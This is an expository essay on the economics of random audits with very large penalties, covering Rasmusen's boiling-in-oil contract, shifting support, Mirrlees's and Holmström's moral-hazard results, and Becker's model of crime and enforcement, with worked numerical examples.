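# Random audits with very large penalties: the boiling-in-oil contract and the conditions under which it deters cheating

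## The parties, the contract and the conditions it must meet

A random audit with a large penalty is a way to keep someone honest without watching them all the time. One party checks a small random share of what another does or reports, and punishes heavily any cheating it finds. Tax authorities audit a fraction of returns, and factory inspectors visit only some sites, because checking everything is expensive and would often cost more than the honesty is worth. Economists and legal theorists have therefore asked whether rare checks with severe penalties can deter cheating as well as constant checking does, and what must be true of the people involved for this to work.

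Suppose a buyer pays a supplier to test each batch of parts before shipping it. The test costs the supplier 1,000, so a supplier who certifies a batch without testing it saves that amount if nobody finds out. The buyer cannot tell by looking whether a batch was tested, but it can pay 400 for an audit that establishes whether it was. For a hundred batches, auditing every one costs 40,000, while auditing five costs 2,000. The buyer would like to audit only five and rely on fear of the penalty to make the supplier test the rest.

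### The parties

Economists call the buyer the principal and the supplier the agent. The principal wants honest conduct and offers the contract or sets the rule. The agent may cheat, so the principal may want to check the agent's conduct or reports. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, defines the agent simply as the better-informed player. He applies the terms to an insurance company and a policyholder who may grow careless about theft, to a plantation owner and a sharecropper, and to society and a criminal deciding how many robberies to commit.

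An agent's reports, like its conduct, can be hard to check. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes his first job at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where he collected figures from the factories for a computer model that would guide investment. The people supplying the figures wanted to know which numbers would secure resources for their own plans. They had reason to distort the figures, and nobody at headquarters could cheaply check them. Holmström came to distrust the data and advised the company to give up the project.

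The auditor, who carries out the check, may be the principal or someone the principal hires. A hired auditor has costs and temptations that the principal does not share.

Three quantities describe the bargain between them. The gain from cheating, g, is what the agent gains if nobody finds out, which is 1,000 for the supplier. This gain can be an expense avoided. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of policing and regulation, count the money a firm saves by not installing pollution-control equipment, and the supplier likewise saves money by skipping the test. The audit rate, p, is the probability that the auditor checks a given act or report. The penalty, F, is what the agent loses when an audit exposes the cheating.

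By the usual convention, an agent caught cheating keeps the gain g and pays the penalty F. A supplier who skips the test, gets caught and pays a penalty of 1,000 therefore ends up as well off as one who ran the test. The penalty must exceed 1,000 to leave a caught supplier worse off, and it must be far above 1,000 to deter cheating when audits are rare.

### How an agent weighs a rare penalty

How much larger depends on how the person facing the penalty weighs an uncertain loss. The simplest measure is expected value, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A penalty of 5,000 that strikes one time in ten has an expected value of 500, because someone who took that risk many times would lose an average of 500 per attempt. That is only half of a sure saving of 1,000, so the penalty is a weak deterrent.

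A risk-neutral agent cares only about expected value, and so is indifferent between losing 500 for certain and a one-in-ten risk of losing 5,000. A risk-averse agent would rather pay the 500, as most people do when they buy insurance. Some people prefer the gamble. The usual model of employment, which Holmström sets out, pairs a risk-neutral principal with a risk-averse agent, on the assumption that a firm can absorb financial swings that would ruin one of its workers.

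A risk-averse agent fears a rare, huge penalty more than its expected value suggests, which helps the principal deter cheating. But if an audit can wrongly condemn an honest agent, risk aversion also makes honest people reluctant to accept the contract.

### What a contract can say, and who will enforce it

Nearly all of these models have the same order of events. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses it. An agent who accepts then acts without the principal observing. Evidence appears afterwards, from an audit or from the results of the work, and the contract fixes what each party pays for each possible finding.

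The need for a court to enforce the contract limits what the parties can usefully put in it. Rasmusen gives the example of a client who promises a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 for any other. No court could enforce this promise, because no court could tell which haircut the barber had given. Likewise, an employer may know that a worker is slacking but be unable to prove it. Before an audit, the buyer of parts may correctly suspect that a batch went untested, but it cannot collect F on suspicion alone. The audit has to turn up evidence that a third party can see too.

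Courts also help the principal keep promises. In his models, Rasmusen assumes that the principal can bind itself to pay an agreed sum after an agreed outcome, because a court would punish a breach. This ability is called commitment. A party can commit when it can bind itself in advance to an audit rate or a penalty, even when carrying it out is no longer in its interest.

Audit schemes depend more on commitment than wage contracts do. If the supplier takes the threat seriously and tests every batch, each audit costs the buyer 400 and uncovers nothing, so the buyer will be tempted to stop auditing. The buyer also may not impose the penalty if bankrupting the supplier would eliminate its only source of parts, and the supplier may guess this. Rasmusen therefore lists the credibility of the punishment, along with its severity, among the conditions that favour this kind of contract.

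### Four conditions

For a scheme of rare audits and large penalties to work, four things must hold at once:

1. The agent prefers honesty to cheating.
2. An honest agent is willing to sign.
3. The auditor prefers carrying out the audit to skipping it.
4. The auditor prefers a true finding to a false one.

Economists call conduct incentive compatible when a party prefers it to every available alternative, given the rules and what the others do. The contract must therefore deter more than simply skipping the test, because the supplier could also test half the parts in a batch, run a cheaper test, or skip the test and forge the log. If the penalty deters simple skipping but leaves forgery profitable, it only changes how the supplier cheats.

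The participation constraint requires that an honest agent be willing to sign the contract. The agent must do at least as well by signing as by refusing, so the buyer's fee has to cover the 1,000 that the test costs and match whatever the supplier could earn from other customers. The fee must also compensate the supplier for risk. Holmström points out that the principal ends up bearing the burden of any extra risk placed on the agent, because the principal must raise the pay to get the contract accepted. If audits never make mistakes, a supplier who intends to be honest can accept a ruinous penalty in the contract, knowing it will never have to pay it. If audits can wrongly penalize an honest supplier, the supplier will want a higher fee or will refuse to sign.

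This constraint fits private contracts better than it fits law, because people don't choose whether the law applies to them. Someone alarmed by the penalties for tax errors can at most avoid the kinds of business where such errors are easy to make. The state can therefore impose risks on honest people without compensating them, whereas a buyer of parts would have to pay suppliers to accept such risks. The risk is a burden on honest people in both cases.

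Carrying out the audit and reporting truthfully must both be incentive compatible for the auditor, just as testing must be for the supplier. The basic textbook model omits these two conditions because the principal in it sees the results of the work without sending anyone to look. Holmström and Rasmusen both state the problem with an incentive constraint and a participation constraint, both on the agent. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the corruption of law enforcers among the extensions to their central theory. In practice, someone has to go to the supplier's plant. An inspector on a flat fee can sign the form without going, one who takes a bribe from the supplier can overlook a missing test, and one who earns a bonus for each violation can invent violations.

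Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Raising F makes cheating less attractive to the supplier, and changing a number in a contract costs almost nothing. But a higher F also increases what an honest supplier would lose from a mistaken finding, which the supplier will notice before signing, and what a guilty supplier would pay an inspector to ignore the cheating. Raising p instead costs the buyer another 400 for each additional batch audited.

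### Where the idea comes from

In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Beccaria argued that the certainty of punishment prevents crime better than its severity, because people fear even a small punishment they cannot escape, while the hope of escape weakens their fear of a large one. He also thought that severe punishments lose their effect over time, and wrote that within a hundred years breaking on the wheel frightens people no more than prison once did. In his view, a punishment need only outweigh the benefit the criminal expects from the crime, after accounting for the certainty of the punishment and the loss of that benefit. He called anything harsher superfluous and tyrannical.

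Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is and the longer it is delayed. He gives an example in *The Rationale of Punishment* in which a crime brings a profit of £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two. To the offender, a £10 punishment is then like a certain loss of £5, so the punishment must rise to £20 to offset the profit.

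Bentham added a rule for habitual offenders, such as people who counterfeit coins or use false weights. A court that catches such a person once should set the punishment to account for all the similar frauds that probably went unnoticed, because otherwise the fraud remains profitable overall. The same reasoning applies to a supplier whom an audit catches with one untested batch. Bentham answered the objection that people driven by passion do not calculate by saying that everyone does, some less exactly than others, and that people who are after money calculate most of all.

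Bentham also saw harm in severity, however. He wanted no more punishment than his rules required, and he thought legislators were far more likely to punish too much than too little.

According to Polinsky and Shavell, economists then largely neglected the subject until the late 1960s. *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay by Becker first published in 1968, revived it. Becker described the essay as a resurrection of Beccaria and Bentham, but he also wrote the problem down formally and, as Polinsky and Shavell note, let society choose the chance of punishment. Bentham had taken that chance as given and had the legislator make up for a low one with a harsher punishment. Becker treated it as something society buys with police, courts and juries, and he knew roughly what it cost, since public spending on seven major felonies in the United States came to about $500 per reported offence in 1965.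 Because detection costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, this leads to Becker's best-known argument, that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders combines a very low chance of conviction with a very high penalty. Becker did not think most criminals were risk neutral, however. The American data he cited seemed to show crime responding more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, which in his model implies that offenders like risk.

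James Mirrlees arrived at rare and severe punishment by studying how to pay someone whose effort nobody can see. Rasmusen cites a 1974 paper of his as an early source, and Holmström (1979) extended his model. In one of Mirrlees's examples, which Holmström retells in his Nobel lecture, output is the agent's effort plus luck that follows a bell curve. The principal pays a fixed wage unless output is extremely low, in which case it punishes the agent. By lowering the output that triggers punishment and making the punishment harsher, the principal can come as close as it likes to what it could achieve by observing effort directly. This works only if there is no limit to how much the agent can be made to suffer. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but he took it seriously because effort plus bell-curve luck is such a natural assumption that he thought the fault had to lie elsewhere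 in the model.

Rasmusen's textbook uses what is now the usual name for this type of contract. A boiling-in-oil contract pays a steady wage except after an outcome that only cheating could produce, which it punishes extremely heavily. His example is a Broadway producer who may embezzle from a show's investors. There is no auditor. The investors always see the revenue, and luck at the box office determines whether an embezzler is exposed, whereas the buyer of parts sets the chance of exposure by choosing p. Rasmusen nonetheless groups his contract with Becker's fines, because both use a very high penalty that the principal seldom has to inflict. Both depend on what triggers the penalty. An honest producer can accept the contract only if no honest production could ever bring in the revenue figure that triggers it.

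## Finding evidence that only cheating can produce

### The Broadway producer

In the first version of Rasmusen's Broadway producer game, the show is equally likely to succeed or fail. The producer gains 50 by embezzling. A success brings in 500 if the producer was honest but only 100 if they embezzled. A failure loses 100 either way, because extra spending cannot save a bad show.

| | Failure (probability 0.5) | Success (probability 0.5) |
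|---|---|---|
| Producer is honest | −100 | +500 |
| Producer embezzles | −100 | +100 |

The contract can set a separate wage for each of the three revenues, written w(−100), w(+100) and w(+500). The investors are risk neutral. The producer is risk averse and could earn 100 elsewhere. To describe risk aversion, economists assign each sum of money x a utility U(x), a number for how much the sum is worth to the person, and assume that people choose the option with the highest expected utility. For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

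An honest producer receives w(−100) or w(+500) with equal chances. An embezzler receives w(−100) or w(+100), plus the stolen 50. Honesty is therefore incentive compatible if

0.5 U(w(−100)) + 0.5 U(w(+500)) ≥ 0.5 U(w(−100) + 50) + 0.5 U(w(+100) + 50),

and the participation constraint is

0.5 U(w(−100)) + 0.5 U(w(+500)) ≥ U(100).

The wage w(+100) appears only in the embezzler's half of the first condition, so the investors can lower it as far as they like to discourage embezzling without reducing an honest producer's pay. Rasmusen's boiling-in-oil contract pays 100 after a revenue of −100 or +500, and minus infinity after +100. An honest producer earns 100 for certain, while an embezzler has an even chance of an infinite loss. The investors' expected profit is 0.5(−100) + 0.5(500) − 100 = 100. This equals the first best, the best result possible when the principal (here, the investors) can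 observe the conduct of the agent (the producer).

A finite punishment can be enough. Rasmusen works out the mildest one that deters embezzlement when U(x) = 100x − 0.1x². The honest wage of 100 has a utility of 9,000, and the 150 that an embezzler takes home after a failure has a utility of 12,750. Honesty is incentive compatible if 9,000 is at least 0.5 × 12,750 + 0.5 U(w + 50), where w is the wage paid when revenue exposes the embezzlement. U(w + 50) can therefore be at most 5,250, so w can be at most about 5.6. Cutting the producer's pay from 100 to 5.6 is enough because half of all embezzlers are exposed by the revenue. For a risk-neutral producer, the cut would have to be slightly larger, to zero.

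This contract pays the producer 100 for losing the investors' money and almost nothing for making them a profit of 100. Rasmusen uses it to argue that, contrary to common belief, higher pay for higher output is not always fair. Here, a principal who paid more for every increase in revenue would partly be rewarding luck.

### What pay should depend on

The boiling-in-oil contract applies what Rasmusen calls the sufficient statistic condition, under which pay should depend on the evidence that best indicates what the agent did, and on output only so far as output is such evidence. Evidence t is sufficient for the agent's action θ, relative to other evidence x, if Prob(θ | t, x) = Prob(θ | t), meaning that someone who knows t learns nothing more about the action from x. The best contract can then ignore x, provided that each party's utility from money is separate from the cost of effort.

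Holmström applies a version of this result, which he calls the informativeness principle, to burglary insurance. Good locks make a break-in less likely, but suppose they do not affect how much a burglar takes. Once a burglary has happened, the insurer learns nothing more about the locks from the size of the loss. It should therefore charge a fixed deductible for any burglary, to encourage precautions, and cover the rest of the loss.

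The Broadway investors do not need to pay a bonus after +500, even though no embezzler can produce that revenue, whereas −100 is equally likely from an embezzler and an honest producer. The punishment after +100 already deters embezzlement, and when the producer is honest, only luck separates a revenue of +500 from one of −100. Paying different wages for the two would only add risk for the producer, which the investors would have to pay for.

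Holmström also concludes that a principal should not add a lottery to the agent's pay once the evidence is in, at least when utility is separable in this way. A random audit is different because the principal randomly chooses where to collect evidence, then sets pay based on that evidence.

Penalties based on the strength of the evidence may not be proportional to the harm done. In *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, the next chapter of his textbook, Rasmusen (2005) supposes that courts could never convict an innocent person of embezzlement, but that the evidence in murder trials is usually less convincing. The theory could then recommend a lighter penalty for murder than for embezzlement. He acknowledges that this conflicts with the common view that punishment should match the harm, and that most countries would not allow boiling in oil even for embezzlers who were certainly guilty.

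### Shifting support

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes that can occur. An honest producer's support is −100 and +500, and an embezzler's is −100 and +100. Embezzlement shifts the support by making +100 possible, so Rasmusen also calls the contract the shifting support scheme.

Cheating can also produce conclusive evidence when output varies continuously. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an agent whose output is effort plus luck, where luck is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the principal wants an effort of 10. An agent who complies will produce between 10 and 11. One who slacks off to 9.8 will produce between 9.8 and 10.8, and so has a 20% chance of falling below 10. The principal can pay a fixed wage for any output of 10 or more and punish anything less, without ever punishing an agent who complies, because an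 output below 10 proves slacking. Slacking less lowers the chance of being caught, but it also saves less effort, so a finite penalty can deter even slight slacking.

Cheating can change the support, the set of possible outcomes, by ruling out some good outcomes without making any new bad ones possible. No result then proves cheating, although a very good one proves honesty. Rasmusen considers boiling in oil inappropriate in such cases.

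He lists four conditions that favour similar contracts when the evidence falls short of proof or the agent can lose only so much. The punishment is severe, the threat to impose it is credible, the agent is not very risk averse, and some outcome is likely under cheating but unlikely under honesty. Risk aversion matters because an honest agent may now be punished through bad luck.

### How better information can ruin the contract

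In Rasmusen's second Broadway game, success can be minor or major.

| | Failure (0.5) | Minor success (0.3) | Major success (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer is honest | −100 | +450 | +575 |
| Producer embezzles | −100 | −100 | +400 |

Only a revenue of +400 now proves embezzlement. The investors can again pay the producer 100 after any other revenue and punish the producer after +400, and their expected profit is again 100. The punishment must be harsher because an embezzler is now caught only one time in five. With the utility function from the first game, the wage after the incriminating revenue must fall from 5.6 to about −107. The producer would have to pay the investors, which a producer without savings could not do.

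The third game has the same revenues, but before the producer decides whether to embezzle, both the producer and the investors learn whether the show will be a major success. If it will not be, they still cannot tell whether it will be a failure or a minor success.

If a major success is coming, the investors can finance the show, deter embezzlement as before and make 575 − 100 = 475. If no major success is coming, revenue of +400 is impossible, and the producer knows it. A producer who embezzles will bring in −100 for certain, but an honest producer will also bring in −100 with probability 5/8. The threat of boiling in oil cannot deter embezzlement here, because nothing the producer does can trigger the punishment.

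The investors can still reward the one revenue that proves honesty, +450, but an honest producer earns that reward with a probability of only 3/8, which makes the producer's pay risky. Rasmusen calculates that the investors would make 6.25 on such a show if they could deter embezzlement for a wage of 100, and he notes that a very risk-averse producer would require more extra pay than that. The utility function from the first game is already risk averse enough to require more than 6.25. The cheapest contract that keeps the producer honest pays 50 after −100 and about 201 after +450. It pays about 106.8 on average, and the extra 6.8 turns the profit into a small loss. The investors therefore finance only major successes, and their expected profit before they learn the news is 0.2 × 475 = 95, compared with 100 if nobody learned anything.

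Advance notice undermines an audit scheme in the same way. If a parts supplier finds out which five batches in a hundred the buyer will audit, it can test those five and skip the other ninety-five, however large the penalty. The buyer has to keep its selection secret until the supplier has either tested each batch or shipped it untested.

### Creating the evidence

When an agent's results reveal little about the agent's behavior, the principal can look for other evidence. Rasmusen imagines a firm called Apex, whose manager must choose between two production techniques. Each technique has a one-in-ten chance of being cheap. The manager can investigate both before choosing, which takes effort, or pick one blindly. The shareholders see only the resulting production cost. They can infer little from it, because even a manager who investigates will find both techniques expensive 81% of the time.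 To make the manager investigate, the shareholders would have to pay 22,026 after a low cost and 0.33 after a high one. The average payment would be 4,185, while the manager could earn 1 elsewhere.

Rasmusen then adds a rival firm, Brydox, in the same situation. If Brydox adopts a cheap technique and Apex does not, the manager of Apex cannot have investigated. The shareholders can pay a flat wage of 2.72, which only compensates the manager for the effort of investigating, and threaten to boil their manager in oil after that one outcome. The comparison would fail if the two managers agreed to pick the same technique without investigating, since their costs would then never differ. Holmström mentions such collusion as a danger when principals judge agents against each other.

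The buyer of parts may be unable to make such a comparison, but an accurate random audit can supply the missing evidence. If the buyer audits 5% of batches, the possible outcomes for each batch have these probabilities.

| | No audit | Audit confirms the test | Audit finds no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier tests the batch | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Supplier skips the test | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

Like the +100 revenue on Broadway, the result in the last column can occur only if the supplier cheats. The buyer can therefore pay the same fee in the first two cases and impose the penalty only in the third, so a supplier who tests every batch bears no risk.

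The economists Milton Harris and Artur Raviv had studied monitors of this kind, which give the principal some chance of detecting any shirking, however slight. In 1979 Holmstrom pointed out that such a monitor is almost as good as seeing the agent's action directly, because a contract based on it can come arbitrarily close to the first best. He considered such monitors of limited interest because most real monitoring cannot be expected to be so good.

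His objection implies that an audit must have some chance of exposing every way of cheating. If the auditor only reads the test log, a supplier who skips the test and forges the log faces the same outcomes as an honest one, so the support no longer shifts. The zero in the top row matters just as much, because if audits sometimes condemn a supplier who did run the test, a guilty finding no longer proves that the supplier cheated.

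### When no outcome is conclusive

Often the principal can find only outcomes that cheating makes more likely. The usual measure of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, here the probability of an outcome if the agent slacks divided by its probability if the agent works. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) gives an example with three levels of output.

| | Low output | Medium output | High output |
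|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Agent slacks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.25 | 4 | 0.2 |

In Stole's example, medium output is the strongest sign of slacking, so the best contract pays least for it, even though low output is worse for the principal. But an agent who works hard still produces medium output a tenth of the time, so any penalty will sometimes fall on hard-working agents, and the principal must pay them for the risk. The principal cannot avoid this cost by penalizing a different outcome, because no outcome is more than four times as likely under slacking as under hard work.

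In Mirrlees's example, where luck follows a bell curve (the normal distribution), the principal can almost find evidence that only cheating could produce. The standard deviation measures the curve's spread, and about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose slacking lowers an agent's average output by one standard deviation. An output three standard deviations below the honest average is then about 12 times as likely from a slacker as from an agent who works as agreed. At six standard deviations below, it is about 245 times as likely, and at ten, more than 13,000 times. Although no output proves slacking, this likelihood ratio rises without limit as output falls. Holmström therefore compares the bell curve to the case of shifting support, in which some outputs are possible only if the agent slacks.

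In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, completed in 1975, Mirrlees (1999) proved that a contract with a fixed wage and a penalty for output below a cutoff approaches the first best as the cutoff falls and the penalty grows. Let the cutoff lie z standard deviations from the average output of an agent who works as agreed, with z negative because the cutoff is below the average. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is its density, the height of the bell curve at z. D is the utility the agent loses when penalized.

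An agent who works slightly harder makes the penalty less likely. For each extra unit of effort, its probability falls by φ(z)/σ, so the agent gains Dφ(z)/σ in expected utility. If k is what the last unit of effort costs the agent, also in utility, the agent will choose the agreed effort only when the gain and the cost are equal:

D × φ(z)/σ = k, and therefore D = kσ/φ(z).

An honest agent falls below the cutoff by bad luck with probability Φ(z). The expected burden on honesty is therefore

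D × Φ(z) = kσ × Φ(z)/φ(z).

As the cutoff moves down, the penalty grows in inverse proportion to the density, while the burden is proportional to the tail probability divided by the density. The table gives both in units of kσ.

| Cutoff (z) | Chance that an honest agent falls below it | Penalty (D) | Expected burden on an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 19 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 226 | 0.30 |
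| −6 | 1 in a billion | 165 million | 0.16 |
| −10 | 8 in a trillion trillion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.10 |

Moving the cutoff from three standard deviations below the average to six roughly halves the burden, from 0.30 to 0.16, but multiplies the penalty by about 730,000. Stole proves the general result that the burden is at most a constant divided by a measure of how strongly an output at the cutoff indicates slacking. With normal noise, this measure grows in proportion to the cutoff's distance below the average, so the burden shrinks roughly as one over that distance. The penalty grows much faster, roughly as the exponential of half the distance squared.

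The principal has to raise the wage to compensate for the burden, and so gains something from every further step down. Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that the principal's problem may then have no optimal contract if pay can be unlimited.

### What the approximation requires

The agent's utility must be able to fall without limit, but the fines need not be enormous, because the penalties in the table are losses of utility. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of wealth, it falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so the principal can impose any of these penalties by leaving the agent a small enough fraction of the wage. If utility is the square root of wealth, ruin lowers it by only a finite amount, and at some cutoff the required penalty is larger than the principal can impose. Holmstrom restricted pay to a finite range in his 1979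 model, partly to guarantee that a best contract exists and partly because an agent's wealth limits the agent's losses.

Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, worked out the best contract for a principal who cannot pay less than some minimum, such as a legal minimum wage. When the minimum rules out the contract the principal would otherwise use, the best contract pays only the minimum over a range of poor results, and above that range pay rises with output, like a salesperson's base salary with a commission above a threshold. If the principal was paying just enough to keep the agent, a small increase in the minimum widens the flat range and makes pay rise more steeply beyond it, because the principal can no longer punish bad results as hard and has to rely more on rewards for good ones.

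The principal must also know exactly how likely very bad luck is. Suppose the principal believes that the standard deviation is 1 when it is really 1.2, and sets the cutoff at 6 below the average. The cutoff is then only five true standard deviations below the average, so an honest agent is about 290 times as likely to fall below it as the principal thinks. The burden rises from 0.16 to about 47. The principal could probably detect an error this large in the standard deviation from ordinary output records, but could hardly use them to check whether the bell curve is still accurate for outcomes that it predicts once in a billion tries.

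The advantage disappears if results follow a Laplace distribution, which is similar to the bell curve but has a sharper peak and tails that thin out more slowly. For any cutoff below the average, the probability of a result below the cutoff divided by the density at the cutoff is the same, about 0.71 when the standard deviation is 1. Lowering the cutoff therefore increases the penalty without reducing the burden on honest agents. Kadan and Swinkels avoid Mirrlees's problem by assuming a limit on how strongly any result can indicate slacking, which the Laplace distribution has but the normal distribution does not.

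The equation for D considers only small changes in effort, so large ones need a separate check. Suppose the agreed effort is ten standard deviations of output and the cost of effort rises with its square. The agreed effort then costs the agent 5 in the units of the table. If the cutoff is one standard deviation below the average, the equation gives a penalty of 4.1. Expected penalties add 0.7 to the cost of working as agreed, for a total of 5.7. An agent who does nothing will almost certainly suffer the penalty, but that costs only 4.1. The agent therefore stops working, although the contract removes any incentive to work slightly less. With the cutoff three standard deviations below the average, the penalty is 226, and stopping costs the agent more than working as agreed.

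Mirrlees warned in the same paper that conditions like this equation may not identify the right contract. Later theorists found assumptions that make these conditions safe to use. But Laffont and Martimort observe that when output is effort plus luck, one of those assumptions requires the probability density of luck to rise from the worst outcome to the best. The bell curve falls to the right of its peak, so anyone using Mirrlees's contract has to check the large deviations directly.

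Finally, the agent must choose effort once, without seeing how the work is going. In Holmström's example, a salesperson with a monthly target can see the running total. Late in the month, if the target is already met or still far off, the salesperson may hold sales back for the next month. Under Mirrlees's contract, an agent could likewise take it easy and work hard only if output neared the disastrous cutoff. In 1987, Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that, under certain assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk, the best contract for this problem pays a base wage plus the same commission on every sale. The agent then has the same reason to make the next sale whatever has happened so far.

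An audit gives the agent less opportunity to adjust in this way. When the buyer picks a batch to audit after it has shipped, the supplier has already either tested it or not, and working harder on later batches cannot change what the auditor finds.

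## Setting the audit rate and the penalty so that cheating does not pay

A supplier who skips a test gains g for certain and loses F with probability p. For a risk-neutral supplier, cheating is worth g − pF on average, so it does not pay if

pF ≥ g, or equivalently F ≥ g/p.

To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the audit rate. If the supplier saves 1,000 by cheating on a batch and the buyer audits one batch in twenty, the penalty must exceed 20,000. At exactly 20,000, the supplier is indifferent between cheating and complying.

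This assumes that an audit always recognizes an untested batch. If the auditor misses half of the untested batches it inspects, a supplier who cheats has only a 2.5% chance of paying the penalty, which must then double to 40,000. Deterrence also depends on what a firm believes about its chance of punishment, as Craswell (1999) points out in *Deterrence and Damages*. If a buyer audits one batch in twenty but its suppliers think it audits one in forty, the penalty must also be 40,000.

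Instead of letting a caught supplier keep the 1,000 it saved, a contract could take this money back and charge the penalty on top. The supplier then keeps g only if no audit finds the cheating, which has probability 1 − p, so cheating does not pay if

(1 − p)g ≤ pF, or equivalently F ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

This penalty is smaller by exactly g, because the caught supplier now loses g separately. That reduction is a larger share of the penalty when audits are frequent. Taking back the gain halves the necessary penalty from 2,000 to 1,000 if the buyer audits every second batch, but lowers it only from 20,000 to 19,000 if the buyer audits one batch in twenty.

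| Audit rate | Smallest penalty if the supplier keeps the gain | Smallest penalty if the supplier forfeits the gain | Audit cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 40 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 0.40 |

All four rows deter a risk-neutral supplier equally well, and the last costs the buyer least, but most of the saving comes from the first cut in the audit rate. Going from 100% to 10% saves the buyer 360 per batch and adds 9,000 to the penalty, while going from 1% to 0.1% saves only 3.60 and adds 900,000. A buyer who doubts that the supplier could ever pay a million therefore gives up little by auditing one batch in a hundred, or even one in ten.

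The penalty also has to apply to each untested batch the auditor finds. Suppose the buyer audits five of a hundred batches and the supplier tests none of them. The supplier saves 100,000, but the auditor finds five untested batches. At 20,000 each, the penalties also total 100,000, so cheating on every batch pays no better than cheating on one. If the contract imposed a single penalty of 20,000 no matter how many untested batches the auditor found, the supplier would come out 80,000 ahead.

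### Becker's model of crime and enforcement

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) traces his interest in the subject to a decision about where to park. He was late to examine a student at Columbia University and had to choose between paying for a car park and parking illegally on the street. He weighed the chance and size of a fine against the price of the car park, chose the street, and got no ticket. On the way in, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect parked cars and how much to fine drivers like him. He then asked the student to work out the best policy for both sides, which he had not yet done himself.

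The buyer of parts wants to stop one supplier from cheating at the lowest cost. Becker's 1968 model covers a whole population of possible offenders, some of whom will offend under any affordable policy, and it looks for the policy that costs society least overall. It starts with the number of offences,

O = O(p, f, u).

Here p is the probability that an offence leads to a conviction, and f is the punishment, expressed as the loss of money that the offender would find equally unwelcome. The letter u stands for everything else that affects the decision, such as what the person could earn legally and how willing they are to break the law. A person offends if doing so has a higher expected utility than other uses of their time, so the number of offences falls when p or f rises.

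Society's total loss is

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

D(O) is the harm that offences do to others, minus what the offenders gain. C(p, O) is the cost of police and courts, which rises with the number of offences and with the share of them that end in conviction. The last term is society's loss from punishment. Courts punish pO offences, and society's loss from each punishment is b times the offender's loss.

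b depends on the punishment. For a fine, it is about zero apart from the cost of collection, because someone else receives the money the offender loses. For prison, it is greater than 1, because the prisoner's loss benefits nobody and taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings. If a sentence is as bad for the prisoner as losing 5,000 and costs taxpayers another 3,000, b is 1.6. The cost to the public also varied widely by punishment. In 1965 the United States spent $0.38 a day on an adult on probation and $11 a day on a juvenile in detention.

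Suppose risk-neutral offenders commit 100 offences a year. One offence in five ends in conviction, the punishment is equivalent to losing 5,000, and each conviction costs 2,000 to obtain. The government then cuts the conviction rate to one in fifty and raises the punishment to 50,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction rate (p) | 20% | 2% |
| Punishment (f) | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected punishment (pf) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
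| Offences (O) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of convictions (C) | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Total punishment (pfO) | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Risk-neutral offenders respond only to the expected punishment, so they commit as many offences as before and do the same harm. The total amount of punishment is also the same, since two people now bear what twenty bore before. Whatever the value of b, society's loss changes only by the 36,000 saved on convictions. The government could repeat this exchange indefinitely, so Becker concludes that it would minimize the loss by "lowering p arbitrarily close to zero" and raising f to match. If offenders are risk averse, the case is stronger, because each exchange also reduces the number of offences.

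This is the maximal-penalty result, although Becker put no upper limit on f. Polinsky and Shavell credit later papers, including one of their own from 1979, with pointing out what his argument implies when there is a limit, such as the offender's wealth. If the fine is below the limit, raising f and lowering p can keep pf constant and save money on enforcement, so the best fine must be at the limit.

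Becker thought this reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders and punished them severely. More police and judges visibly cost money, while punishing fewer convicts more harshly has no obvious cost. This could create steady political pressure to spend little on policing and make up for it with harsher sentences.

### Why Becker did not recommend minimal detection in general

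His model gives a different answer if offenders like risk. Suppose an offender has 100 and faces a 20% chance of being convicted and losing 50. The expected burden of punishment is the probability of conviction times the utility the offender would lose. The table compares three offenders, whose utility is the square root of their money, the money itself, or its square.

| | Risk averse (square root) | Risk neutral (money) | Risk preferring (square) |
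|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in burden if p rises by a tenth | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Increase in burden if f rises by a tenth | 12.4% | 10% | 6.3% |
| Punishment needed to keep the burden constant if p falls to 15% | 63 | 67 | 100 |
| Expected punishment (pf) after that change, originally 10 | 9.4 | 10 | 15 |

A percentage increase in p therefore deters more than an equal percentage increase in f only if the offender prefers risk. Becker proves this by comparing two slopes of the utility curve. The effect of raising p depends on the average slope over the range of money the offender would lose, from 50 to 100 in the example. The effect of raising f depends on the slope at the bottom of that range, where the extra punishment falls. For someone who prefers risk, the curve gets steeper as money increases, so the average slope is greater than the slope at the bottom.

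In the last column, a government that cuts the conviction rate by a quarter must double the punishment to deter the risk-preferring offender as well as before. The doubled punishment takes everything the offender has. Expected punishment rises by half, and if the punishment is prison, society bears the cost of the increase. Below a conviction rate of 15%, no punishment within the offender's means deters as well as the original policy.

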